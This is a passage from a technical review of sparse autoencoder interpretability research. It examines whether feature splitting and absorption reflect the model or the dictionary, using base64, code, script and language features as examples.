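Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that a dictionary of unlimited size would end up with only one feature active at a time, which is quite different from a list of the model's features. Suppose two features with directions at right angles are active at 3 and 4 on some token. The L1 penalty depends on their sum, 7. A single new feature pointing in the combined direction could reconstruct exactly the same activations at a strength of √(3² + 4²), or 5. With no limit on size, the dictionary can keep lowering its loss this way until each feature covers the samples along one ray, a half-line starting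 from the constant b in the decoder. For base64, that could mean a separate feature for nearly every distinct activation the format produces.

Dorrell's result undermines the idea that enlarging the dictionary will eventually reveal the right set of features, at least with an L1 penalty. It doesn't show that the division into letters, digits and encoded text is arbitrary, because it applies to an ideal form of dictionary learning that has no encoder, and to dictionaries far larger than A/2.

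Experiments on small networks give the conjecture a little more support. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three simple logical tasks, which limit how many meaningful features there can be. It then increased the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off, although a coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether. At 0.01, the count kept rising at every size tested. So a finite set of features can emerge over a practical range of dictionary sizes, but only if the L1 coefficient is set suitably. The researchers also knew roughly how many features to expect in these tasks, whereas no one has a comparable figure for base64.

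## Deciding whether a split belongs to the model or to the dictionary

Sparse autoencoder training favours combined features, so a larger dictionary could gain a feature for digits in base64 even if the model doesn't represent them as a unit. Suppose the model represents "base64" and "digit" as two perpendicular unit vectors, and a digit inside a base64 string has both at strength 1. If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, their activations add 2 to the L1 penalty. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activations but adds only √2, or about 1.41.

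The combined feature cuts the penalty on these tokens by about 30% with no loss of accuracy. It takes up one place in the dictionary, which matters less in a large dictionary than in a small one. The base64 feature then no longer has to be active on digits, because the combined feature already supplies its contribution. The result would look much like run A/1, where A/1/2357 mainly covers letters in base64 and A/1/2364 mainly covers digits.

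The reduction in total strength depends on the angle between the two directions. The two separate features need a total strength of 2, while the combined feature needs 1.73 if their cosine similarity is 0.5 and 1.95 if it is 0.9. A TopK SAE limits the number of active features instead, so using one feature rather than two lets another feature be active, whatever the angle.

Combining the two directions also works well only if their strengths keep a steady ratio. If the base64 direction had strength 2 and the digit direction had strength 1, the halfway feature alone would leave a squared error of at least 0.5.

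### Why a model might use a joint code

Bricken and colleagues have the same worry about their many features for "the", each specific to a different context. A model could use a compositional code, with one direction for "the" and another for physics, or a local code, with a single direction for "the" in physics text. Local codes are sparser, so the team accepts that the L1 penalty may push the dictionary too far towards them. If so, a better method might recover the compositional features from the same model.

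They nevertheless think the model itself probably uses joint codes to some extent, because a joint code allows a sharper prediction. With separate directions, the model's logits after "the" in a physics paper would have to be the sum of two effects, one for words that follow "the" and one for words common in physics.

Suppose physics text multiplies the odds of "spacetime" by 20, and a preceding "the" multiplies them by 3 in any text. Adding logits multiplies odds, so the two effects together give a factor of 60. If the right factor after "the" in physics text is 300, the model has to supply a further factor of 5 only when both conditions hold, because strengthening either direction would make "spacetime" too likely elsewhere.

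The word "die" is a clearer case because it is an article in German but a verb or a noun in English. Adding a general effect for "die" to a general effect for German would poorly predict what comes next.

### Do the effects add?

These explanations make different predictions about a two-by-two comparison. Let s be the MLP block's average contribution to the score of some next token. The interaction is

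s(base64 digit) − s(base64 letter) − s(other digit) + s(other letter)

If the interaction between the two effects is zero for every next token, the effects add, and two separate directions are enough. In the one-layer model, a researcher can make this comparison without an SAE by averaging the MLP activations in each of the four settings and converting the averages to logits with the model's own weights.

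The scores in this table are invented, and the next token is a digit.

| Current text | After a letter fragment | After a lone digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0 | −4 |
| Base64 | +3 | −1 if the effects add |

A measured value near −1 in the last cell would favour a compositional code, whereas −6 would mean that the model treats the pair specially. Both rows should use the same letter fragments, such as "fr", because otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of base64 with the effect of unusual tokens.

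A nonzero interaction isn't conclusive either, because ReLU neurons rarely respond to two things exactly additively, even in a network with shuffled weights. A better test would replace the activations at base64 digits with the additive prediction and check whether the model gets worse at predicting the next token.

Bricken and colleagues did not make this comparison for base64 digits. They found that the digit feature, A/1/2364, gives digits much lower logit weights than A/1/2357 does. But an additive code would produce this difference too, because the tokenizer rule behind it also holds outside base64.

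In random base64, the ideal effects of the context and the current token on the next-token logits add exactly. After a lone digit, subtracting a large number from every digit's logit rules out another digit. It also raises the other characters' probabilities by the right amount, because converting logits to probabilities rescales the remaining ones. The same subtraction works outside base64. A joint code for digits in base64 therefore wouldn't sharpen the model's predictions, which makes the digit feature a stronger candidate for a dictionary artifact than the feature for "the" in physics.

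The regularity behind the digit feature is still real, and the model may well use it, but we do not know whether the model has a separate unit for the combination. A model with one small MLP block may not achieve the ideal subtraction and may have learned a special correction for base64 instead. Only measuring its activations would settle this.

The test doesn't work for A/1/1544, the feature for base64 that encodes ASCII text. Unlike digits, encoded text never occurs outside base64, so one of the four settings doesn't exist. Ordinary readable text can't replace it because its tokens are quite different. Distinguishing encoded text could help the model predict its recurring fragments, but the published evidence includes no comparison of the predictions.

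For encoded text, the question is whether the model represents one kind of base64 text with a general base64 direction plus a component specific to that kind. Dictionary learning is particularly bad at representing that structure.

### Absorption and the first-letter experiments

*A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies features for the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. A feature for words starting with S should be active on "short", but it may be inactive there because the dictionary also has a feature for "short" itself. The narrower feature has absorbed the general one's role on that word. Anyone using the general feature to find words starting with S would miss some of them, with no obvious pattern.

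The arithmetic is the same as for base64 digits. The dictionary uses two activations on "short" if both features are active, but only one if the direction for "short" also includes the "starts with S" component. According to Dorrell, Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when the narrow feature is active only where the general one is. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of when dictionaries merge related features, reports that Chanin's group also found that absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries.

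The Arabic script feature is inactive on the prefix ال ("al-"), where A/1/3134 is active instead. This could be an example, but the evidence is only five tokens. The model itself may also treat the prefix separately, because the rest of a noun or adjective follows ال, so the best prediction there differs from the best prediction after an ordinary letter.

A linear probe could help distinguish these explanations. The researcher would train it to separate Arabic tokens other than ال from non-Arabic tokens, then test it on ال. If the probe classifies ال as Arabic, the model's activations on the prefix share a direction with other Arabic text, and the gap comes from the dictionary. If the probe fails, the feature may describe the model correctly. The same test on a model with shuffled weights would show how much of the probe's success comes from the text alone.

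A/1/3450 makes tokens that begin a new letter more likely, so activating it at the first byte of a split letter would make the prediction worse. That is enough to explain why it is usually off there, without appealing to absorption.

### Why an ideal dictionary drops the general feature

Dorrell shows that an ideal dictionary cannot contain a feature that is active only when another feature is active. The proof uses the fact that a dictionary isn't optimal if a small change to the activations would lower the loss.

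For two features whose directions are at an angle θ, the resulting condition uses the second feature's activations, shifted to have mean zero and then rescaled so that "off" becomes −1. Across the samples where the first feature is off, the range of these rescaled values must include −cos θ. The same must hold with the two features swapped.

Let the first feature be "base64" and the second "base64 that encodes text". Whenever the first is off, the second is off too, so its range is the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so both features point in the same direction and are duplicates. An ideal dictionary therefore can't keep both a general base64 feature and a feature for one kind of base64, even if the model represents both.

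Mutually exclusive features have no such problem. "Other base64" is sometimes on when "encoded text" is off, so its range is wide. Dorrell finds that mutually exclusive features are stable at any angle if each is off at least half the time. Both splitting and absorption produce such features. Splitting replaces the general feature with one for each kind, while absorption keeps the general feature but restricts it to cases that no narrower feature covers.

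The lack of a general base64 feature in A/1 is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a general base64 direction. The single feature in A/0 does not cleanly measure such a direction either. Dorrell also shows that if a dictionary contains only the general feature, that feature's direction must tilt towards the narrower property the dictionary leaves out, even if the general and narrower directions are at right angles in the model.

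The digit split has a different cause in this theory. Base64 also contains letters, and digits also occur in dates, so neither "base64" nor "digit" occurs only where the other does. The condition therefore allows the dictionary to keep both features, and a combined feature appears only because the dictionary has room for it.

Dorrell also gives a test for whether another feature can lower the loss. If the penalty is written as 2λ times the sum of activations, another feature can lower the loss when any sample has a reconstruction error longer than λ. When the active features are at right angles, the penalty shrinks each activation by λ. A token with one active feature then has an error of exactly λ, which is just within the limit. A token with both "base64" and "digit" active has an error of λ√2, or about 1.41λ, so a combined feature would lower the loss.

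Dorrell also tested the condition on a real SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among its 3,700 sufficiently active features broke the condition. Pairs did break it when Dorrell applied the SAE to code or to French or German Wikipedia, which differ from its training text, but none did on English Wikipedia.

One of the violations in code involved a feature that responds to stray spaces in prose and to indentation in code. In code, it was active wherever a second feature responded to nested indentation, but on the SAE's training text that second feature responded to islands and beaches. Researchers looking for format features often run a dictionary on long passages of code or base64, where two features may look like parent and child when they are not.

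### Merging and splitting in theory

Zhang and colleagues derive a boundary between using one general feature and using several narrow ones. They call the use of one general feature "absorption", but Chanin and colleagues use that word for almost the reverse, so "merging" is a clearer term.

Their example is a family such as fruit, with members apple, banana and pear. Each member's direction is the sum of a shared part v and an individual part of length α. The individual parts are at right angles to v and to one another. Suppose k members are present at once. The loss adds a penalty of λ for each active feature, however strong it is.

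- With one feature per member, reconstruction is perfect and the cost is λk.
- With one general feature, the individual parts go unexplained, which costs α²k, plus λ for the feature.

Merging is cheaper when λ is above

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 when two members are present and 0.33 when four are. Merging gets more attractive as more members appear together, because one general feature replaces more narrow ones.

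Kinds of base64 token usually don't appear together in this way. A fragment consists of letters or of digits, so k is 1. The narrow features then add λ to the loss and the general one adds λ + α², so splitting always gives a lower loss if the dictionary has room. This holds however small α is, and whether or not the model's later computation uses the difference. In a dictionary of limited size, small and rare differences would presumably be among the last to get their own features.

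Zhang and colleagues first checked the formula by calculating the costs on artificial data. It predicted the boundary to within 15% in all 30 settings, which mainly confirms the algebra. A better test used trained TopK SAEs, which switched within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had families of 16 members, the SAEs kept a general feature along with features for the individual parts.

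The results from a language model are harder to interpret. The team used SAEs for Pythia-160M, took families of nouns from WordNet, and measured whether each family matched a general feature better than it matched features for its individual members. A higher predicted boundary should mean less merging, so the two should correlate negatively. On held-out families, the correlation was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11.

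They had chosen these measures on other families, using a different one for each layer, after their preregistered measure failed. The plan required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the preregistered measure gave +0.41, and they traced the positive correlation to family size. The later results held up on new families and in comparison with randomly assembled ones, so the dictionary does seem to have some family structure. However, these tests don't show that λ_c determines whether a real dictionary splits a format.

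The team also added general and narrow directions to the model's activations at layer 6. Both raised the correct category's score by a median of 0.052. A successful intervention may therefore show that a group of related directions matters without showing whether the model uses the general direction or the narrow ones.

### Trained dictionaries may not reach the optimum

In practice, an SAE may fall well short of the ideal dictionary. Plascencia (2026) tested this in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using artificial data made from 256 known directions in 64 dimensions. In some versions, half or all of the directions formed parent-child pairs, with the child active only when its parent was. Theory for a single pair predicts a dictionary with one feature for the parent and one for the parent and child combined.

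None of 200 SAEs recovered all 256 directions, and none contained a combined feature for any pair. The SAEs reconstructed the data nearly perfectly, but they used 10 to 28 times as many active features as it required, and most of their directions were far from the true ones. Training for twice as long made almost no difference in the setting that had come closest. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the usual small batches over a wider range of settings, gave the same result.

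Duplicates of a true direction occurred only with 512 features, the largest size tested. They appeared in 5 of the 20 main runs at that size. Plascencia counts duplicates as splitting, although they would be copies of one feature, unlike the letter and digit features in A/1.

These conditions were unfavourable, with about eight directions active at once in only 64 dimensions, and other studies with artificial data have recovered many of the true features. So the result doesn't show that real dictionaries are this poor. But it does mean we can't safely assume that an SAE has split base64 in a certain way because that split would minimise the loss. Dorrell's GPT-2 test doesn't remove this doubt, because a dictionary can meet the condition without being optimal.

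### Comparisons between dictionary sizes

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes can show whether a feature is new, but not always where it came from. In the test by Leask and colleagues, adding A/1/2364 to A/0 would probably make reconstruction worse, which would confirm that the larger dictionary had divided an existing feature. But the result would be the same whether the model used a joint code for base64 digits or the L1 penalty had combined two separate directions.

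Leask and colleagues also decomposed the features themselves, by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". If A/1/2364 broke down into a base64 part shared with A/1/2357 and a digit part shared with features for dates and prices, that would support the compositional explanation. It wouldn't prove it, because a model with a joint code would probably also place related features close together, and the second SAE is itself trained to produce sparse decompositions.

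Another approach is to check whether the number of features levels off as dictionaries grow. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, it did so on small logical tasks unless the L1 coefficient was too low. The paper interprets the continued rise at a low coefficient as arbitrary subdivision, like a coastline that gets longer when measured with a shorter ruler.

Their count isn't a simple tally of features. They calculate each feature's share p of all activation, and then

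F = exp(−Σ p ln p)

F equals the number of features when all have equal shares, but rare features add little to it. If a base64 feature with 1% of all activation splits into two equal halves, F rises by only about 0.7%, so many rare formats could split without changing F much. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 features were active but F was only 5,600. That measurement used a single dictionary, so it can't show whether the count would level off in a language model.

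Splitting might also continue without limit if some features are continuous families, or manifolds, as Bricken and colleagues suggest. For example, if activations of length one are spread evenly around a half-circle and only one feature is active at a time, the worst squared error is 0.25 with three evenly spaced features, 0.07 with six and 0.02 with twelve. Each larger dictionary improves the reconstruction, but the boundaries between its features don't correspond to anything in the data.

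The model's confidence that it is reading base64 might rise steadily along a string, with its activations changing direction as it rises. If so, the SAE might divide this gradual change into separate features for different positions in the string. Neighbouring features would then blend into each other, and their boundaries would probably move if the researcher retrained the SAE. This explanation fits lone digits poorly, because a token either is a lone digit or isn't.

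### Training methods that keep general features

If the loss causes the general feature to go missing, a different loss might bring it back. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. The first group of features must reconstruct the activations on its own, the first two groups must do so together, and so on. If an early base64 feature doesn't fire on digits because a later feature covers them, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction gets worse.

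Zhang and colleagues calculate how this changes their boundary. If the first feature is fixed to the shared part of a family, an individual part is worth another active feature when α² is greater than λ, however many members are present. A small difference between letters and digits might then get no feature of its own, whereas a large enough ordinary SAE would still split them.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds parent and child features into the dictionary. Each child has an assigned parent and can be active only when the parent is. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss requires the upper levels to reconstruct the activations before the lower levels add detail. During training, the method moves unused children to parents that are active often or leave large errors.

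One paper compared four kinds of SAE on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, each with about 24,000 features. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had less splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs at every sparsity level tested. The fourth kind, which chooses features one at a time by matching pursuit, reconstructed the activations best but had more splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs.

Cao and colleagues also found that identifying parents and children from activations alone can be misleading. This matters for base64 because Bricken and colleagues traced splits mainly through activations. One feature with no clear meaning seemed to be the parent of many others simply because it was active on about 20% of tokens. Another feature responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but one of its apparent children responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time feature was only weakly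 active.

Their remedy is to train a linear probe for whatever activates the child, then check that both features' decoder directions align with the probe's. For A/0/45 and A/1/2364, this would mean training a probe for digits in base64. If A/0/45's decoder direction had little similarity to the probe's, its activity on digits might be incidental. A good match would support a connection between the two features, but again wouldn't show that the model has a separate unit for the pair.

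If a Matryoshka or tree-structured dictionary contains a general feature that an ordinary dictionary lacks, the training method may explain the absence. This doesn't establish that the model represents the general feature, because these methods reward hierarchy just as the L1 penalty rewards combination, and they might produce a parent for a family that the model doesn't represent as a family. Cao and colleagues' examples are topics, such as times and company names, so we don't know how these SAEs would divide base64.

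### Checking a new split

Someone who finds that a larger dictionary has split a format feature could work through these steps:

1. Confirm the connection on text similar to the SAE's training data. The new features should together cover the old one's tokens, and their decoder directions should align as well as their activations.
2. Look for a tokenizer rule, such as the joining of adjacent digits. A rule of this kind makes the difference in the text real, but doesn't require a separate unit in the model.
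3. Check whether the narrower property also occurs outside the format. If it does, test whether the two effects add.
4. Train a probe for the format on one part of the split and test it on the other, with a shuffled model for comparison. Success suggests a shared direction that the dictionary has divided.
5. While the model processes real text, replace one narrow feature's direction with its sibling's at the same strength. If predictions barely change, the model makes little use of the difference.
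6. Retrain the SAE with another seed, another sparsity setting and a hierarchical method. A boundary that moves each time probably comes from the dictionary. One that stays put still needs the fifth test, because all these methods could be picking up the same unused difference.

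## Code, scripts and languages in larger models

Predicting base64 or DNA well requires little more than the format and the current token. Source code and Arabic text also have grammar and meaning, so a feature that is active throughout a Python file might track code in general, Python in particular, or something the program does. Larger models are also harder to study because each of their many layers needs its own dictionary, and a feature's direction no longer directly shows its effect on the output.

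Most research on format-like features in larger models concerns programming languages and human languages. No published study appears to have tested a base64 or DNA feature in a large model the way Bricken and colleagues tested theirs, with a proxy, ablation and dictionaries of several sizes. The evidence for those two formats in larger models is only indirect.

### What a code feature tracks

A researcher can separate the possibilities by changing one thing about a program at a time.

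| What the feature tracks | Should stay on after | Should turn off after |
|---|---|---|
| Code in general | Translating the program from Python to C | Describing the program in English |
| One programming language | Renaming the variables | Translating the program from Python to C |
| A piece of syntax, such as a list of arguments | Changing the arguments | Moving on to the next statement |
| An error | Translating the program, bug included | Fixing the bug |

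Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, made such comparisons in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. One feature in the smallest dictionary, 1M/1013764, activated on a misspelled variable in a short Python function, where "right" was typed as "rihgt".

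The feature also activated on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python. It didn't activate when the team put the typo into walking directions in English, so it doesn't detect typos in general. It also activated on division by zero and on a function call to repeat a word −1 times, neither of which involves a misspelling. A typo in a code comment would be a useful further test, because the program would still run.

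The team then clamped the feature to three times its highest observed activation, and the model responded to correct code with an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times that value, the model responded to faulty code with the output the correct version would have produced. Both settings are extreme, and the negative one cannot occur naturally because the encoder's ReLU prevents negative activations.

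A second feature, 1M/697189, activates on the names of functions that add numbers. It activated on a function called "bar" if "bar" did addition or called another function that did, but not if "bar" multiplied. When the team fixed this feature at five times its maximum activation, the model's output gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2, and described the function as returning a sum.

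Neither of these features is a format feature, since a feature for code in general should be active on all of these programs, correct or not. The context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for single programming languages are closer to format features. The Claude features show that activating only in code is weak evidence that a feature tracks code as a format. Templeton and colleagues also suspect that many other features represent errors, so a program could contain a bug without activating 1M/1013764.

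Melo, Mamede and colleagues used many more programs in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025), but they tested only prediction. They ran pairs of Java functions, one buggy and one fixed, through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. They picked the features whose activations differed most within pairs and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on them to recognise the buggy version.

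| Dataset | Pairs of functions | Best F1 score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub-Bug Java | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

F1 combines precision and recall (the share of faulty functions that the classifier catches). Half of the functions are faulty, so a classifier that called every function faulty would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The HumanEval score is no better than that. The 0.89 is much better but comes from a test set of only 36 functions (a fifth of 90 pairs).

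The classifiers outperformed transformers that Melo and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. This suggests that the features carry some information about bugs, but not that either model uses it. The classifiers could also be relying on code that repairs often add, such as a check for missing values.

### Where code features lie in the dictionary

The base64 features in the one-layer model had similar directions. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for a similar pattern on a much larger scale, in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block. Their best measure of how often two features occur together was the phi coefficient:

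φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁ₓ n₀ₓ nₓ₁ nₓ₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are on, n₀₀ the number in which both are off, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only one is on. The terms under the root are the total numbers of blocks in which each feature is on and off. Suppose each of two features is on in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If both are on in 10 blocks, as independent features would be on average, φ is 0. If both are on in 60, φ is about 0.56.

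The team grouped the features by these scores, without using the features' directions. With two groups, one was active mainly in code and mathematics and the other in English prose. With three, the prose group split roughly into dialogue and scientific papers. The researchers chose the number of groups, so this doesn't show that the model has a single category for code and mathematics.

They then checked whether features in the same group also had similar directions. They compared the groups with a second grouping based only on directions, and the agreement was 954 standard deviations above the result for shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

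Those figures apply to the whole grouping, not to the code and mathematics group alone. They also measure how confidently we can rule out chance, rather than how tightly the groups cluster. With 16,000 features, even a modest tendency to cluster could be many standard deviations from chance.

Li and colleagues leave open why the clusters form. The model may give related features similar directions because they have similar effects, but the SAE could also produce some of the similarity. Suppose the model has mutually perpendicular unit directions for "code", "bracket" and "variable". If one SAE feature combined "code" and "bracket" equally, and another combined "code" and "variable" equally, their cosine similarity would be 0.5, even though the bracket and variable directions have a similarity of zero. Absorption would make such combinations more likely, so we can't tell from the cluster alone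 whether the dictionary has divided a general code direction among many narrower features.

### Script, language or bytes

The proxy for the Arabic feature in the one-layer model used Unicode blocks, which can't distinguish Arabic from Persian because Persian uses a version of the same script. A feature that matches this proxy could respond to the script, the Arabic language, or the bytes that encode the letters. Testing the feature on different texts would distinguish these explanations.

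| Text | Script feature | Arabic-language feature | Feature for bytes D8 and D9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic in its usual letters | On | On | On |
| Persian | On | Off | Mostly on |
| Arabic in Latin letters | Off | On | Off |
| Arabic in presentation forms | On | On | Off |

Presentation forms are a second set of Arabic characters that Unicode keeps for compatibility with older software. They look like ordinary Arabic letters, but each takes three bytes, beginning with EF. Text in these characters is rare, so a feature might stay inactive simply because the model doesn't recognise them.

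The same problem affects the main published evidence on script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted Hindi and other languages into Latin letters and compared the features associated with each version. To select features by how unevenly they activate across languages, they found the share of each language's tokens that activate a given feature, rescaled the shares to sum to one, and calculated the entropy. A feature active on 40% of Hindi tokens and 1% of tokens in each of four other languages would have an entropy of about 0.43, while one equally common in all five would have an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61.

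The features for the native and Latin versions had little overlap, typically below 0.3, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Overlap with English was near zero, so the models weren't treating Hindi in Latin letters as English. Shuffling the words in a sentence changed the features much less, and for languages with distinctive scripts the overlap often stayed above 0.7.

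In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) objects that models rarely see Hindi or Chinese in Latin letters, so this conversion changes both the script and how natural the text is. Serbian avoids the problem because its speakers regularly use both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one to the other without losing anything. Karne compared all the features active at the last token of 300 sentences and averaged the results over the layers of Gemma 3 27B.

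| What differs | Texts | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.73 |
| Wording | An English sentence and a paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

These dictionaries have 10 to 20 features active at a time on average. If two texts each activate 15 features, an overlap of 0.73 means they share about 13, and an overlap of 0.50 means they share 10.

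In *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), Karne had run a smaller version of the experiment on five Gemma models, using 30 sentences and larger dictionaries. Overlap between the two Serbian scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while overlap between unrelated sentences fell from 0.42 to 0.21. Larger models therefore seem better at recognising the same content in either script.

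Verma et al. and Karne seem to disagree about how much script matters because they count different features. Karne counts every active feature, including those for a sentence's topic, and most of these stay active when the script changes. Verma et al. count only features they selected for being tied to one language. A feature for Devanagari, the script of Hindi, would pass that selection but stop activating when Hindi is written in Latin letters. In the Serbian comparison, a similar script feature would be one of the two or three in fifteen that changed.

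Both results are consistent with a model that has some features for script and many more for meaning. Unfamiliar spelling can't fully explain the Hindi result, because the larger models that Verma and colleagues tested could translate the Latin versions fairly well and still showed little overlap. The Serbian test may miss some script features, because most written sentences end in a full stop, which is the same character in both scripts, and a feature that needed a Cyrillic letter would be inactive on that character.

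Script also affects how far to trust a feature's label. Karne selected features that had topic labels and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features were inactive on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. That ratio is an upper limit, because the English paraphrase rewords a sentence Karne used to select the features. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer. Features were inactive on the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one, and their labels did not indicate this difference.

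### Languages that share a script

Researchers can look for language features without changing the alphabet by comparing languages that share a script. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares ten languages in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. It scores each feature by its average activation in one language minus its average in the other nine.

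Spanish and French had different top features, which a single feature for Latin letters couldn't explain. But the two languages weren't completely separate, because in six layers of Gemma 2 2B the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish. Arabic was the only one of the ten languages in Arabic script, so its top feature could track either the script or the language. Adding Persian and Urdu to the sample would help show which.

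Deng and colleagues also tested whether these features respond to individual words or to the surrounding text. They wrote sentences that ended in a noun and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. The Spanish feature was weak on French and Korean nouns by themselves. When those nouns followed Spanish text, the Spanish feature became stronger and the French and Korean features became weaker. So these features depend partly on context, as a format feature should, although the Spanish feature was still strongest on Spanish nouns.

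### Removing language features

Deng and colleagues then removed the top two features for each language, one layer at a time. They used directional ablation, which replaces the activations x with

x′ = x − d(d · x)

where d is the feature's direction, with length one. The ablations in the one-layer model subtracted only the feature's own contribution. This version removes everything along the direction, even where the feature is off, so it also weakens any other feature with a similar direction.

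Removing a language's features raised prediction loss much more in that language than in others. Removing French features also raised the loss on Spanish in some layers, as expected given the features the two languages share, but barely affected Japanese. In some layers, removing both French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. One explanation is that either feature can partly compensate when the other is removed.

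Two other teams chose features differently. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) needed text in only one language. The team collected the features active in every one of 100 sentences, then discarded those also active in all of 100 sequences of random tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 languages and required features to be common in one and less than half as common in any other.

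| Study | How often the feature must be on | Effect of removal or suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | No minimum | Loss rises much more in the target language |
| Wong and colleagues | At least once in every sentence | Loss rises in the target language and hardly changes in others |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Over 10% of tokens and at least 98% of examples | Perplexity rises in the target language, with relatively little effect on others |

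Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the three results are consistent. The methods also found few of these features. Wong and colleagues usually found fewer than five per language in Llama 3.1 8B. Andrylie and colleagues found 540 among the two million features in the dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B, or about 36 per language across all 16 layers. Both teams could also change the language a model wrote in by adding these features to its activations.

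English was an exception. Wong and colleagues found few English features, and removing them made almost no difference. They suggest that English is mixed with general concepts because the models learned mostly from English text. Their filter may also be one reason they found so few. Nearly every sequence of random tokens contains some Latin letters, so the filter would discard a feature for Latin script.

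The same filter would probably keep a feature for a rarer script. If 3% of the vocabulary were Chinese tokens, only about 70% of random 40-token sequences would contain at least one, so a feature for Chinese characters would pass the filter and count as specific to Chinese. Ablating it would also look highly selective, because none of the other languages tested in detail uses those characters.

Language features had their largest effects in later layers, possibly because the model has fewer layers left to infer the language again from the surrounding text. Andrylie and colleagues also found that features in later layers increasingly favour tokens from their own language. These features may therefore serve more to influence the model's output than to detect the language of its input, much like the features in the one-layer model.

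An ablation can also lower perplexity without improving the model. When Verma and colleagues set Hindi-specific neurons to their average values on English text, perplexity fell to 0.31 of its normal level, but the model had begun to write fluent English. They studied neurons rather than SAE features, but the same problem could arise when ablating a format feature, so it helps to read some of the output.

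### Features that stay on through a passage

None of these selection rules requires a feature to stay active throughout a text. In a 30-token French sentence, a feature that activates once could meet Wong and colleagues' rule, and one that activates four times could pass Andrylie and colleagues' token threshold. A feature for a few very common French words might therefore qualify, although it would be closer to a single-token feature than to a format feature.

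A simple measure of persistence is the average length of a feature's runs (unbroken stretches of tokens on which it is active). Suppose a base64 feature skips one token in five at random, perhaps because a separate feature covers digits. Its runs would average only five tokens, even in a string hundreds of tokens long. Counting the two features as a family, active whenever either feature is, would recover the full length. Researchers should therefore look for related features before concluding that the model has stopped representing the format.

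The training loss of a standard SAE does not favour long runs, because it is an average over separate samples, each containing the activations at one token. Rearranging the tokens after recording their activations would leave that average unchanged. Each token's activations still contain some information about earlier text, because the language model's attention blocks have already mixed it in.

The SAE loss doesn't reward a feature for staying on across consecutive tokens, so a long run is fairly good evidence about the model. If a base64 feature stays on across hundreds of different fragments, the model's activations at those tokens probably have something in common. Gaps are less informative because the loss doesn't penalise a feature for turning off and back on either, so a gap could easily come from how the dictionary divides the format.

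*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) mentions two newer methods that use the order of tokens, TFA from Lubana and colleagues and T-SAEs from Bhalla and colleagues, and credits them with recovering features that are more abstract in time. Researchers could directly test how useful such methods are for text formats by checking whether they find a single base64 feature where an ordinary SAE finds several.

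A simplified loss shows why they might. It adds a penalty for each feature, equal to μ times the squared change in the feature's activation from one token to the next. As before, we assume that "base64" and "digit" are perpendicular directions of length one, and we consider a single digit with letters on both sides.

| Dictionary's description | L1 penalty at the digit | Penalty for changes |
|---|---|---|
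| The base64 feature stays on, and a digit feature comes on for one token | 2λ | 2μ |
| The base64 feature turns off, and a combined feature comes on for one token | 1.41λ | 6μ |

When μ is more than about 0.15λ, the persistent base64 feature has the lower loss of the two. A small reward for consistency could therefore be enough to remove the gap at digits.

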